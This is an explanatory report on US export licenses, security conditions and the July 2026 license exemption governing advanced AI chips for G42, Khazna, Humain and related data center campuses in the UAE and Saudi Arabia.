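# Security conditions on construction and equipment for US-linked AI data centers in the Gulf

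## The Gulf AI campuses, their builders and what the United States wants to prevent

Since 2024 the United States has let American companies ship advanced AI chips to large data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, on condition that the operators secure the sites and keep out Chinese equipment and users. An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of specialised processors that train AI models and run them for customers. The industry measures a site's capacity by the electric power it can use, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Saudi Arabia's data centers had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*). The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi alone has a planned capacity of 5 GW.

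### The companies

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the Emirati side. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the company, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* lists Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, among G42's investors. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies, with no final decision. Core42 is G42's subsidiary for AI infrastructure and cloud services, according to Ithildin, an anonymous research site.

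Khazna Data Centers, another G42 company, develops the buildings and leases them out. Older documents on its ownership are out of date. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, gives G42 60 percent and the state telecoms company e& 40 percent. Data Center Dynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers* then reported a $2.2 billion deal for G42 to take over the e& stake. Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025) confirms that e& has left, that G42 holds the majority and that two minority investors have joined, but gives no percentages. Although e& is no longer a shareholder, it still provides connectivity, which matters to anyone checking a Khazna site. CSIS found that, as of February 2024, e& had also agreed to keep working with Huawei, the Chinese equipment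 maker, on infrastructure that includes data centers.

MGX, one of the new investors in Khazna, is an AI investment company that Mubadala, G42 and a state technology council set up in March 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both MGX and G42, so companies he chairs own most of Khazna.

Humain is the Saudi counterpart. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, established it in May 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts the stake of Aramco, the state oil company, at 49 percent. A month earlier, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) described Humain simply as PIF-owned. The 49 percent figure is thinly sourced, but both descriptions can be true if PIF has kept the majority, and the Saudi state owns Humain either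 way.

### The sites

The UAE and the United States unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus on May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 will build and several American companies will help operate. Its first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners, according to G42's own statement, published by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

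The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is not yet operating. In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings for this capacity and that they were entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and controls before normal operation. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that crews are mobilising for the next phase. A photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) calls the first phase complete, but this applies only to the 200 MW, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and a twenty-fifth of the planned campus.

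Microsoft's UAE sites came earlier and work differently. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Khazna is the main developer of its AI data centers in the country. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes Microsoft as running its Azure cloud inside buildings that G42 owns.

Humain's plans are large, but most of its sites are at an early stage. It aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, and a contractor has won the infrastructure work for a 6 GW Humain campus, which would be larger than the one planned in Abu Dhabi, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start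 Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) puts Humain's Oxagon campus at 360 MW, opening in stages from late 2027; the two figures may describe different stages or different plots. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that the company is seeking a contractor for a 100 MW site in Riyadh worth about $1 billion. Humain also has projects with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Nvidia, and one planned with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Semafor's *Saudi set to announce slew of AI deals with US firms* (2025) reported on the eve of its announcement. Two loans that Humain signed in November 2026 also reflect this early stage, as one pays for power connections for up to 1 GW while the other buys chips for only roughly 25 MW.

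The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has so far changed plans for the campuses more than their construction. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. By September, The Straits Times reported, Emirati officials were revising the 5 GW plan, and four people familiar with the plan expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering underground halls, mountain sites for military data, interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase was to continue with added protection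 from air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned, and Humain also says its timeline is unchanged.

The table shows who does what. It draws on Chavez for the 2025 projects, CSIS for Khazna's role for Microsoft, MEED and Arab News for Oxagon, and Semafor for xAI.

| Site | Owner | Builder | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | G42, probably through Khazna | G42 for the buildings; OpenAI, Oracle and others expected for the computing | OpenAI |
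| Microsoft's sites, UAE | G42 | Khazna | G42 for the buildings; Microsoft for the cloud | Azure customers, including G42 |
| AWS–Humain "AI Zone", Saudi Arabia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | AWS for the cloud | Humain, for its language models |
| Nvidia–Humain "AI factories", Saudi Arabia | Humain | Not stated | Humain | Saudi government, industry and universities |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain and DataVolt | Not stated | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to 50 MW under a preliminary deal |
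| xAI–Humain site, Saudi Arabia (planned) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; xAI is a partner |

The gaps matter because some party must carry out each security duty, and at several Saudi sites outsiders cannot yet tell who that party is.

### Four dangers

According to Chavez, the reason to export the chips is that the projects tie Gulf infrastructure to American suppliers while China's own chips are still catching up. CSIS describes similar reasoning under President Biden, that other governments will accept awkward conditions to get better technology. The objection is that the UAE also has close ties to China, including $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. One senior Emirati official told CSIS that the country had to decouple from China in AI, but only "in that isolated part of our economy". A partisan report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee repeats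 fears that the UAE is becoming a conduit to China for American AI technology. The technology could reach China through the UAE in several ways, and a measure that stops one may not stop the others.

The simplest risk is that someone removes processors from the site, or redirects a shipment before it arrives, and sells the chips to a buyer who could not have obtained them lawfully. This is the classic form of diversion, the transfer of chips or their computing power to an unauthorised party. It is also the easiest form to detect, because a missing processor leaves an empty slot and an inspector can compare serial numbers with a list.

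A customer in another country can rent processors in Abu Dhabi over the internet, and CSIS warns that computing power can be diverted this way even when the hardware is secure. Because the chips stay in place, counting them does not detect this. The operator has to know who its customers are and who is behind them, which is harder when a barred company can act through a foreign subsidiary. TNW reports that US officials have already worried about Chinese firms buying advanced servers through subsidiaries abroad.

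Another concern is the theft of model weights, the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other chips elsewhere. CSIS argues that hosting weights abroad raises the risk of theft, particularly where a data center's security is weak. The owner may not notice the theft because they still have the original, and a later export ban would not recover the copy.

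The fourth danger is that companies that build or equip a site could retain access to it. Network switches, cameras, door locks and cooling controls often connect to the site's networks, and a firm that made, installed or maintains them may retain access for years. A builder could also leave a cable route that isn't on any drawing. Such access matters mostly because it could enable the other harms, by letting an outsider copy weights or use processors without appearing on any customer list.

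Unlike the others, this last problem is best dealt with before construction ends. An operator can tighten customer screening or recount its chips later, but it cannot easily look behind a finished wall, and replacing the network once the processors are running means interrupting service to paying customers. Evidence is also easiest to collect during construction, when an inspector can photograph a cable run before the ceiling covers it and record which crew installed it. Replacing equipment later can be expensive. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, though a good part of it had already lost much of its value.

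Most of the time for inspecting the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi has passed, and panels now cover whatever the builders checked or failed to check. The next phase and nearly everything Humain plans can still be inspected before the panels go up. The redesign after the Iranian attacks adds sites, backup power and jamming equipment, so there are more suppliers and crews to vet.

### How an export control reaches a building abroad

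The United States can influence how Gulf AI data centers are built because it controls exports of the chips they need to operate. It has no direct authority over construction sites in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and American export law does not generally stop a Gulf developer from hiring a Chinese contractor.

The legal basis is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Whether a shipment of advanced chips needs a license depends partly on its destination and recipients. The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, including A:5 (favorable), D:4 (restricted) and D:5 (countries under an arms embargo, including China). The recipients are the ultimate consignee, which is the party abroad that finally receives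 the item, and the end users. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties, including Huawei, that need a license to receive controlled goods.

When a sale needs a license, BIS can approve the exporter's application, refuse it or approve it with conditions. A condition is a duty specific to that license, such as a limit on who may use the chips. BIS can use conditions to regulate matters that the EAR does not otherwise cover, including the equipment in the building and the people who work there. Chavez expected the Gulf licenses to ban Chinese-origin technology and personnel and to give American officials a right of inspection. Chips remain subject to the EAR after delivery abroad, so reselling them to a third country may need American permission.

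The United States has the most leverage before chips ship. It cannot easily recover processors already installed in Abu Dhabi, but it can stop the next shipment, and campuses built in phases over many years will keep needing more. The UAE has been in export-control country group A:5 since July 2026, and G42 can buy advanced chips without a license until about April 2027. Saudi Arabia does not have that status, as Hancock notes.

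### The two agreements

The May 2025 agreement with the UAE set up a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The four-paragraph official summary is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. In it, the United States promises to support the 1 GW data center and the wider campus "while meeting robust US security standards", and both governments promise to make Emirati investment in America easier. A joint working group is to start within 30 days and monitor progress. The summary does not name the standards or mention inspection rights or penalties.

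In its release on the campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and for approved cloud providers, and that the UAE had committed to preventing diversion. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments under the "Regulated Technology Environment", G42's set of controls for places that hold American technology. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for chips. Chavez gives a preliminary figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American firms operating in the UAE. Five months after the announcement, he wrote that the detailed security conditions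 and their enforcement were still unresolved.

The Saudi agreement followed in November 2025, when the crown prince met President Trump. The day before, sources told Semafor that under the proposed terms Saudi Arabia could get a large volume of chips for certain pre-approved uses without a new request each time. The signed terms may differ. If they kept this provision, the security questions would shift to the pre-approval stage, when many of the buildings that will house the chips do not yet exist.

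## Export licenses for the chips and the conditions written into them

Advanced chips have reached Gulf data centers mainly through individual export licenses since October 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many other countries. BIS had observed Chinese companies using third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

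### How an individual license works

The exporter usually applies for the license, not the data center. Under the EAR, only someone in the United States can apply to export goods from the country, but a foreign company can apply to reexport controlled goods from one foreign country to another. The applicant names the goods, their quantity and value, the buyer, the ultimate consignee, the end users and the intended use. BIS estimates in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that submitting an application takes 29.7 minutes. Getting an answer for a Gulf data center takes much longer, because officials want to know who owns the building, who will run it and who will rent the processors. Sheikh Tahnoun and G42 executives travelled to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to negotiate for chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip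 talks* (2025).

A license covers only the goods, parties and uses declared in the application. If a license named one address in Abu Dhabi and Emirati officials then spread the campus over several sites, as they considered doing after the Iranian attacks, the exporter would probably need BIS's agreement before sending chips to any other address.

The license holder is responsible for meeting the conditions, except where BIS assigns one to another party. The EAR also require the holder to tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and BIS can demand their written acknowledgment. This is simple enough for a consignee named in the application, but a landlord is harder to bind. G42 owns the buildings at Microsoft's UAE sites and Khazna develops them, but the 2024 license required Microsoft to keep barred people out. Microsoft can do this only if its contracts with G42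 and Khazna give it a say over who enters the sites, and Khazna needs similar terms in its contracts with builders. Microsoft would be responsible for a breach even if the subcontractor that caused it had never seen the license.

American law also applies to foreign companies that handle the chips. A Gulf operator that hands licensed chips to another company in the same country without permission can violate the EAR, even if it never signed an agreement with the US government. However, BIS long held that providing computing through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, reaching that conclusion in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a license condition was the main legal way to stop a Gulf operator from renting processors to a Chinese company.

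BIS closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the owner or operator of a foreign data center needs a license if the site starts providing significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Sites that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender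 systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers.

Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the new rule about whether earlier deployments of this kind were lawful, so an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion cannot assume its past rentals are safe.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, each willful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI chips, twice the transaction value will usually be greater. CSIS put the cost of chips for one gigawatt at $20–24 billion in early 2025, and the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips. At those rates, 35,000 chips would cost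 about $1.4–1.7 billion, and the maximum fine could reach $3 billion if BIS treated the whole order as one transaction.

A Gulf company with few assets in America might never pay such a fine, but losing its chip supply would still hurt it. BIS can revoke a license, bar a company from receiving American goods or put it on the Entity List. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens to lower the export-control status of countries whose governments tolerate evasion, so one operator's breach could affect every other buyer in the country.

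### The 2024 license for a Microsoft site

The conditions for one Microsoft-operated site in the UAE are better known than those for any later approval, but only through leaks. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* attributes most of the terms to two unnamed people. A third said the approval came in September 2024. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

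According to these people, Microsoft had to prevent access to the facility by personnel from D:5 countries or on the Entity List. The ban covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation with headquarters in China. The third person said it also covered individuals under US Treasury sanctions. Since the ban applied to people physically in China, "access" presumably includes logging in from abroad.

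The reported terms do not make clear which construction workers are allowed. If the test is where people are and who employs them, a Chinese citizen who lives in Abu Dhabi and works for an Emirati contractor might pass, while an Emirati employed by a Chinese firm would fail. If "from" a D:5 country refers to nationality, the Chinese citizen would fail too, as would Lebanese and Sudanese workers, whose countries are also in the group. G42 bars all Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, according to Semafor, but the license itself may have been less strict.

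The license also prohibited the use of the site and its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. As Axios reported it, this condition did not mention inference (running a finished model). It had little effect on Microsoft, which planned to use its new UAE data centers for inference, according to CSIS. The company's chief executive had told investors in October 2024 that it was turning away customers who wanted raw processors for training. The November 2026 rule is broader in this respect, since BIS now counts the volume of computing power and exempts only recommender systems.

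Microsoft's contract with G42 contains further restrictions that are separate from the license. CSIS cites reporting that the deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and that G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. If G42 broke one of these terms, Microsoft could act against it as a business partner, but BIS could act only if the license contained a similar condition or the conduct otherwise violated the EAR.

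In October 2024, CSIS researchers toured a 21 MW data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, where the controls reportedly included the Commerce Department's license requirements. They found this account plausible and consistent with normal industry practice but could not fully verify it. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation but did not fund their paper.

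### The approvals of 2025

The next licenses went to American companies. In a November 2025 blog post, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had received new licenses in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 additional A100 chips to the UAE in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. The A100 dates from 2020, so the number of physical chips is far smaller. Microsoft had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licenses from the Biden administration. Smith attributed the new approvals to updated and stringent safeguards. This is the company's description of its own compliance, and an inspector would need the license to check it.

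In October, Bloomberg reported that the United States had approved exports worth billions of dollars to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor reported that the approvals followed an Emirati promise to invest in the United States, and that G42's own applications were still unresolved. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had built its security framework "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". Semafor noted that because G42 already met industry standards, it had few improvements left to offer. If the sites were already secure enough, the remaining obstacle was probably political, or a shortage of officials to process the applications, as the risk analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested at the time. She thought that the Saudi deals were stalling even more.

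The Commerce Department announced its approval of chip sales to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Each company received approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gives no further detail. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". The present tense suggests that officials announced the approvals before they had settled every term.

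The quantity is also ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a unit that joins two AI processors to a conventional one, while the department refers to "chips", so the limit could mean 35,000 AI processors or 70,000. An inspector checking a count against the limit would need to know which number applies.

The approvals cover only a small part of the planned capacity. At the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 35,000 chips would fill about 70 MW, or roughly a third of the first phase of Stargate UAE. The rest would have to come from later approvals or from chips that American partners import under their own approvals. A single campus may therefore hold chips under several licenses, with different holders and perhaps different conditions. It makes sense for the builder to apply the strictest conditions to the whole site, because a shared corridor or loading dock can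 have only one access policy.

G42 has not needed a license for advanced chips since July 2026. Under the EAR, once goods no longer need a license, the exporter and the foreign consignee are no longer bound by any condition that would not apply to a license-free shipment. Unless G42's approval overrides this rule, the company may have been free since July of some of the license conditions it accepted eight months earlier. Its promises to Microsoft and the two governments are separate from the license.

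### Five kinds of condition

The best public guide to what a Gulf license contains is a short list in the CSIS paper. Documents that G42 showed to CSIS listed five kinds of export license requirement: Entity List restrictions, conformity inspections, notification of BIS about noncompliance, record retention and computer security monitoring. The paper names these requirements but does not quote their wording. The table shows what each would ordinarily involve at a data center, though an actual license may require more or less.

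| Condition | During construction | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List restrictions | Screen contractors, installers and their owners before they start, and again when a subcontractor changes | Screen customers, staff and maintenance firms, and repeat this when BIS adds names |
| Conformity inspections | Let inspectors compare the building with the declared design, before panels cover the cable routes | Let them check chips, access controls and later alterations |
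| Notice of noncompliance | Tell BIS if a barred firm has worked on the site or the design has departed from what the exporter declared | Tell BIS about missing chips, barred users or failed controls |
| Record retention | Keep drawings, delivery papers, gate logs and photographs of hidden work | Keep chip inventories, access logs and customer files |
| Computer security monitoring | Install and test the sensors, log storage and network links | Watch for intrusions and suspicious use, and investigate alarms |

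The Entity List does not, by itself, forbid anyone to buy from listed companies such as Huawei, so a developer could install a Huawei switch in Abu Dhabi without breaking the Entity List rules. A ban on Huawei equipment needs its own license condition or a promise in a contract. A clean screening report therefore does not prove that a building is free of Chinese hardware. A contractor could still break these rules during construction, for instance by giving a listed company controlled technical documents so that it can bid for work.

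A developer often has to settle the design, and sometimes start building, before the exporter has a license, so it has to guess what a conformity inspector will later want to see. Dated photographs and a log of crews cost little and would satisfy most versions of the condition. The CSIS list doesn't specify who carries out the inspections. CSIS cites reporting that US Defense Department contractors audit the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses that China could exploit, but those audits may be part of a separate arrangement.

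The duty to notify BIS relies on companies to report their own mistakes honestly. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce penalties, which gives companies some incentive to report. How well the duty works also depends on details that are not public, such as the deadline for reporting and how serious a lapse must be to require it. A missing rack of processors should trigger a stronger response than a visitor signing in under the wrong company name, and a site manager needs to know which lapses must be reported.

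The Export Administration Regulations generally require records to be kept for five years, and the period starts again if the exporter learns of a later reexport or diversion. A license can require a longer period. The main practical difficulty is that the builder holds most of the construction records and may leave the site or go out of business long before the period ends. The operator should collect these records at handover because it may not be able to recreate them later.

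Monitoring is the only one of the five that could reveal a breach of the training ban in the 2024 license. Screening identifies customers but does not show what they do with the processors. G42 told Semafor that its systems detect fluctuations in computing load that could indicate someone is training a large model. This would help, but the operator would still need to match the signal with its customer files to identify the user.

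The same G42 documents separately list more than 100 security controls that the company had adopted voluntarily. Dropping one of these may be unwise but not a breach, so anyone judging compliance needs to distinguish them from the required controls. CSIS judged that many of the measures, required and voluntary, looked standard for commercial data centers, and that nobody could assess their strength against a hostile state without much more technical detail. A G42 executive complained to CSIS that compliance was making the company's costs too high and driving customers to less restricted competitors.

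### The dispute over secrecy

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in January 2026 that the Commerce Department should publish the security requirements for G42 and Humain. Chipmakers and data center operators would then know what to build before they committed billions of dollars, and every trusted partner would have to follow the same rules. He wanted the standards to cover physical security, cybersecurity and preventing technology from leaking to restricted countries. He also asked for a fixed timetable from approval to delivery, because chips lose much of their value during administrative delays.

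The institute favors large-scale exports to the Gulf, and Soliman mostly argues for making them easier. But people on the Emirati side had made similar complaints to CSIS in 2024. The G42 executive who objected to the costs wanted the United States to standardize its requirements and apply them to companies worldwide. An Emirati official said that American rules were clear for individual companies but not for the country as a whole.

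There are good reasons for some secrecy. The Export Control Reform Act generally requires officials to withhold information from license applications unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. An application for a data center may contain prices, customer names and floor plans. Details of a site's alarms or inspection schedule would help someone who wanted to avoid them. Officials may also want to set stricter conditions for one company than for another without having to defend the difference in public. This is the weakest reason, because it also allows them to set looser conditions for a company with good political connections.

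None of this justifies withholding everything. The government already publishes detailed security standards for its own computer systems, on the view that a sound control should work even when attackers know about it. BIS could state which nationalities and employers it bars from a site, which equipment it rules out, and what a company must report and how quickly, while keeping each building's layout and customers secret. Contractors need this information when they bid. At present they have to rely on the license holder, which may overstate the requirements to be safe or to blame Washington for an unpopular decision.

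Publishing the requirements would also let outsiders judge whether they are rigorous. The Commerce Department's statement does not show whether the terms of the November 2025 approvals are stricter or looser than those of the 2024 license.

### Saudi Arabia at the end of 2026

Humain still needs a license for advanced American chips. This follows from the recent rules taken together, though no official text among them says so explicitly. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, as CSIS noted in early 2025. The October 2023 rule requires licenses for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, and Squire Patton Boggs' *semiconductor and advanced computing export control rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia among them. Unlike the UAE, the kingdom has not moved to A:5 since then.

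The rules changed several times in between, but this result for the kingdom stayed the same. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS kept enforcing the license requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and confirmed this in the Federal Register in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and restored the older requirement for the same three groups.

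American companies in Saudi Arabia appear to need licenses too. In November BIS added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. The exemption covers only those five countries. AWS could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter files the reports, but would need one for its "AI Zone" with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

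Humain may soon use up its approval for 35,000 GB300-equivalents if it keeps expanding at this rate. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 MW of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 MW for an American customer that The National could not name. Humain expects the expansion to include about 27,000 processors, with the first due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, following in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is more than three quarters of the limit, if the limit counts single processors. The newer chips are more powerful, so each may count as more than one GB300, but the Commerce Department has not said how it would convert them. The American customer might have its own license, in which case Humain would use less of its allowance.

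The agreement of November 2025 may have made licensing easier for Humain, if the signed terms kept the pre-approved uses that Semafor had described. One broad license could cover those uses without appearing in the published rules. A contractor on a Saudi site should therefore ask Humain or its American partner for the license conditions that apply to the work, and get them in writing before the design is final. If the exporter does not yet have a license, the parties should agree in the contract who will pay for any alterations the conditions later require.

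## Which UAE buyers no longer need a license since July 2026

Since July 10, 2026, the UAE's government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Every other buyer in the country still needs one. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register (91 FR 43034) four days after it took effect.

### How the exemption works

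BIS moved the UAE out of two restricted Country Groups, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile technology), and into A:5, which mostly contains close American allies. The chip controls had applied to the UAE because it was in D:4. On its own, the move would have opened chip sales to the whole country, because BIS was enforcing the license requirement for A:5 countries only on sales to Chinese-owned companies.

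BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE but added an exemption. A shipment needs no license if the ultimate consignee and all end users are listed as approved for chips in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. A:5 status alone does not exempt a company's AI chip purchases.

The law firm Covington says the legal basis depends on how powerful the chip is. For less powerful chips, BIS named the UAE in the regulation. For the most powerful ones, it relied on a worldwide requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had left in the text. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so exporters should check the current wording. A buyer not on the list should assume it still needs a license.

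Chips can be shipped without a license only if the ultimate consignee and every end user, "not just the purchaser", are on the approved list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). A leasing company that only pays for the racks apparently does not need approval. An approved company still needs a license to transfer its racks to an unapproved company within the UAE.

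The exemption sets no limit on quantity, according to *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* (Eastland and King, Bloomberg). It does not restrict G42 to particular sites either, since BIS left the address column for the Emirati companies blank. If G42 spreads its campus over several places because of the Iranian attacks, it can apparently send chips to any of them without asking BIS. Moving chips from Abu Dhabi to Saudi Arabia would still require a license.

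### Who is on the list

The table gives the list as BIS published it in July. It also covers License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters ship certain other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras, without an individual license.

| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a license | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
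| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and grantees | Only with their own entry | Only with their own entry | – |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises favorable review | No | – |

Khazna, which develops G42's data centers, is not on the list of approved companies. The American entries cover all subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary and Core42 has a separate entry, so G42's other companies probably have no approval. Khazna can still own a building where approved companies keep their racks. But it should not appear on the shipping papers as the ultimate consignee, which could easily happen if its staff run the loading dock. Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, all partners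 in Stargate UAE, are not on the list either.

BIS made a weaker promise to MGX, saying in the introduction to the rule that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the company for semiconductors and servers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this statement is not in the regulation itself, so MGX's shipments still go through individual review, and BIS can attach conditions to the licenses. Two companies with the same chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, could therefore hold identical chips under different legal duties.

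Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. The rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no role in this decision. If the Secretary approves, BIS then starts the process of adding the company, so an exporter should wait until the company appears on the list.

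BIS will consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it does not say which documents to send. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) suggests sending material on the compliance program, the company's structure and the planned use. A data center developer would benefit from adding its site security plan and the names of its main contractors.

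### The deadline for G42 and Core42

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Egan and colleagues give April 10, which is 270 days after the rule's publication, but the date in the published text is April 6.

In its introduction, BIS says the two companies must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. But the regulation itself ends both approvals automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and has no provision for a change of nationality. On a strict reading, G42 could complete a sale to American investors in March and still lose its approval if BIS had not issued a notice.

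BIS does not define "US company", as Morgan Lewis notes. Elsewhere in the EAR, any company organised under American law is a "US person". By that standard, a new holding company in Delaware might be enough, even if the same people in Abu Dhabi kept control. BIS could instead require an American headquarters or majority American ownership. It describes the eight American companies on the list as headquartered in the United States. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

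Neither American majority ownership nor US incorporation would change who can enter the buildings in Abu Dhabi, but they affect security in different ways. American majority owners could replace managers who ignored the rules, while incorporation would mainly make it easier for US authorities to pursue the company in court.

G42 has not announced any such change. According to TNW, the exploratory talks that Bloomberg reported in September were about bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment. With four months left, a new approval from BIS looks more likely than a completed sale.

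BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, as the law allows, and could presumably remove a company from the list the same way. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership is the only structure that would not need renewing, because it "converts a licence into a property right".

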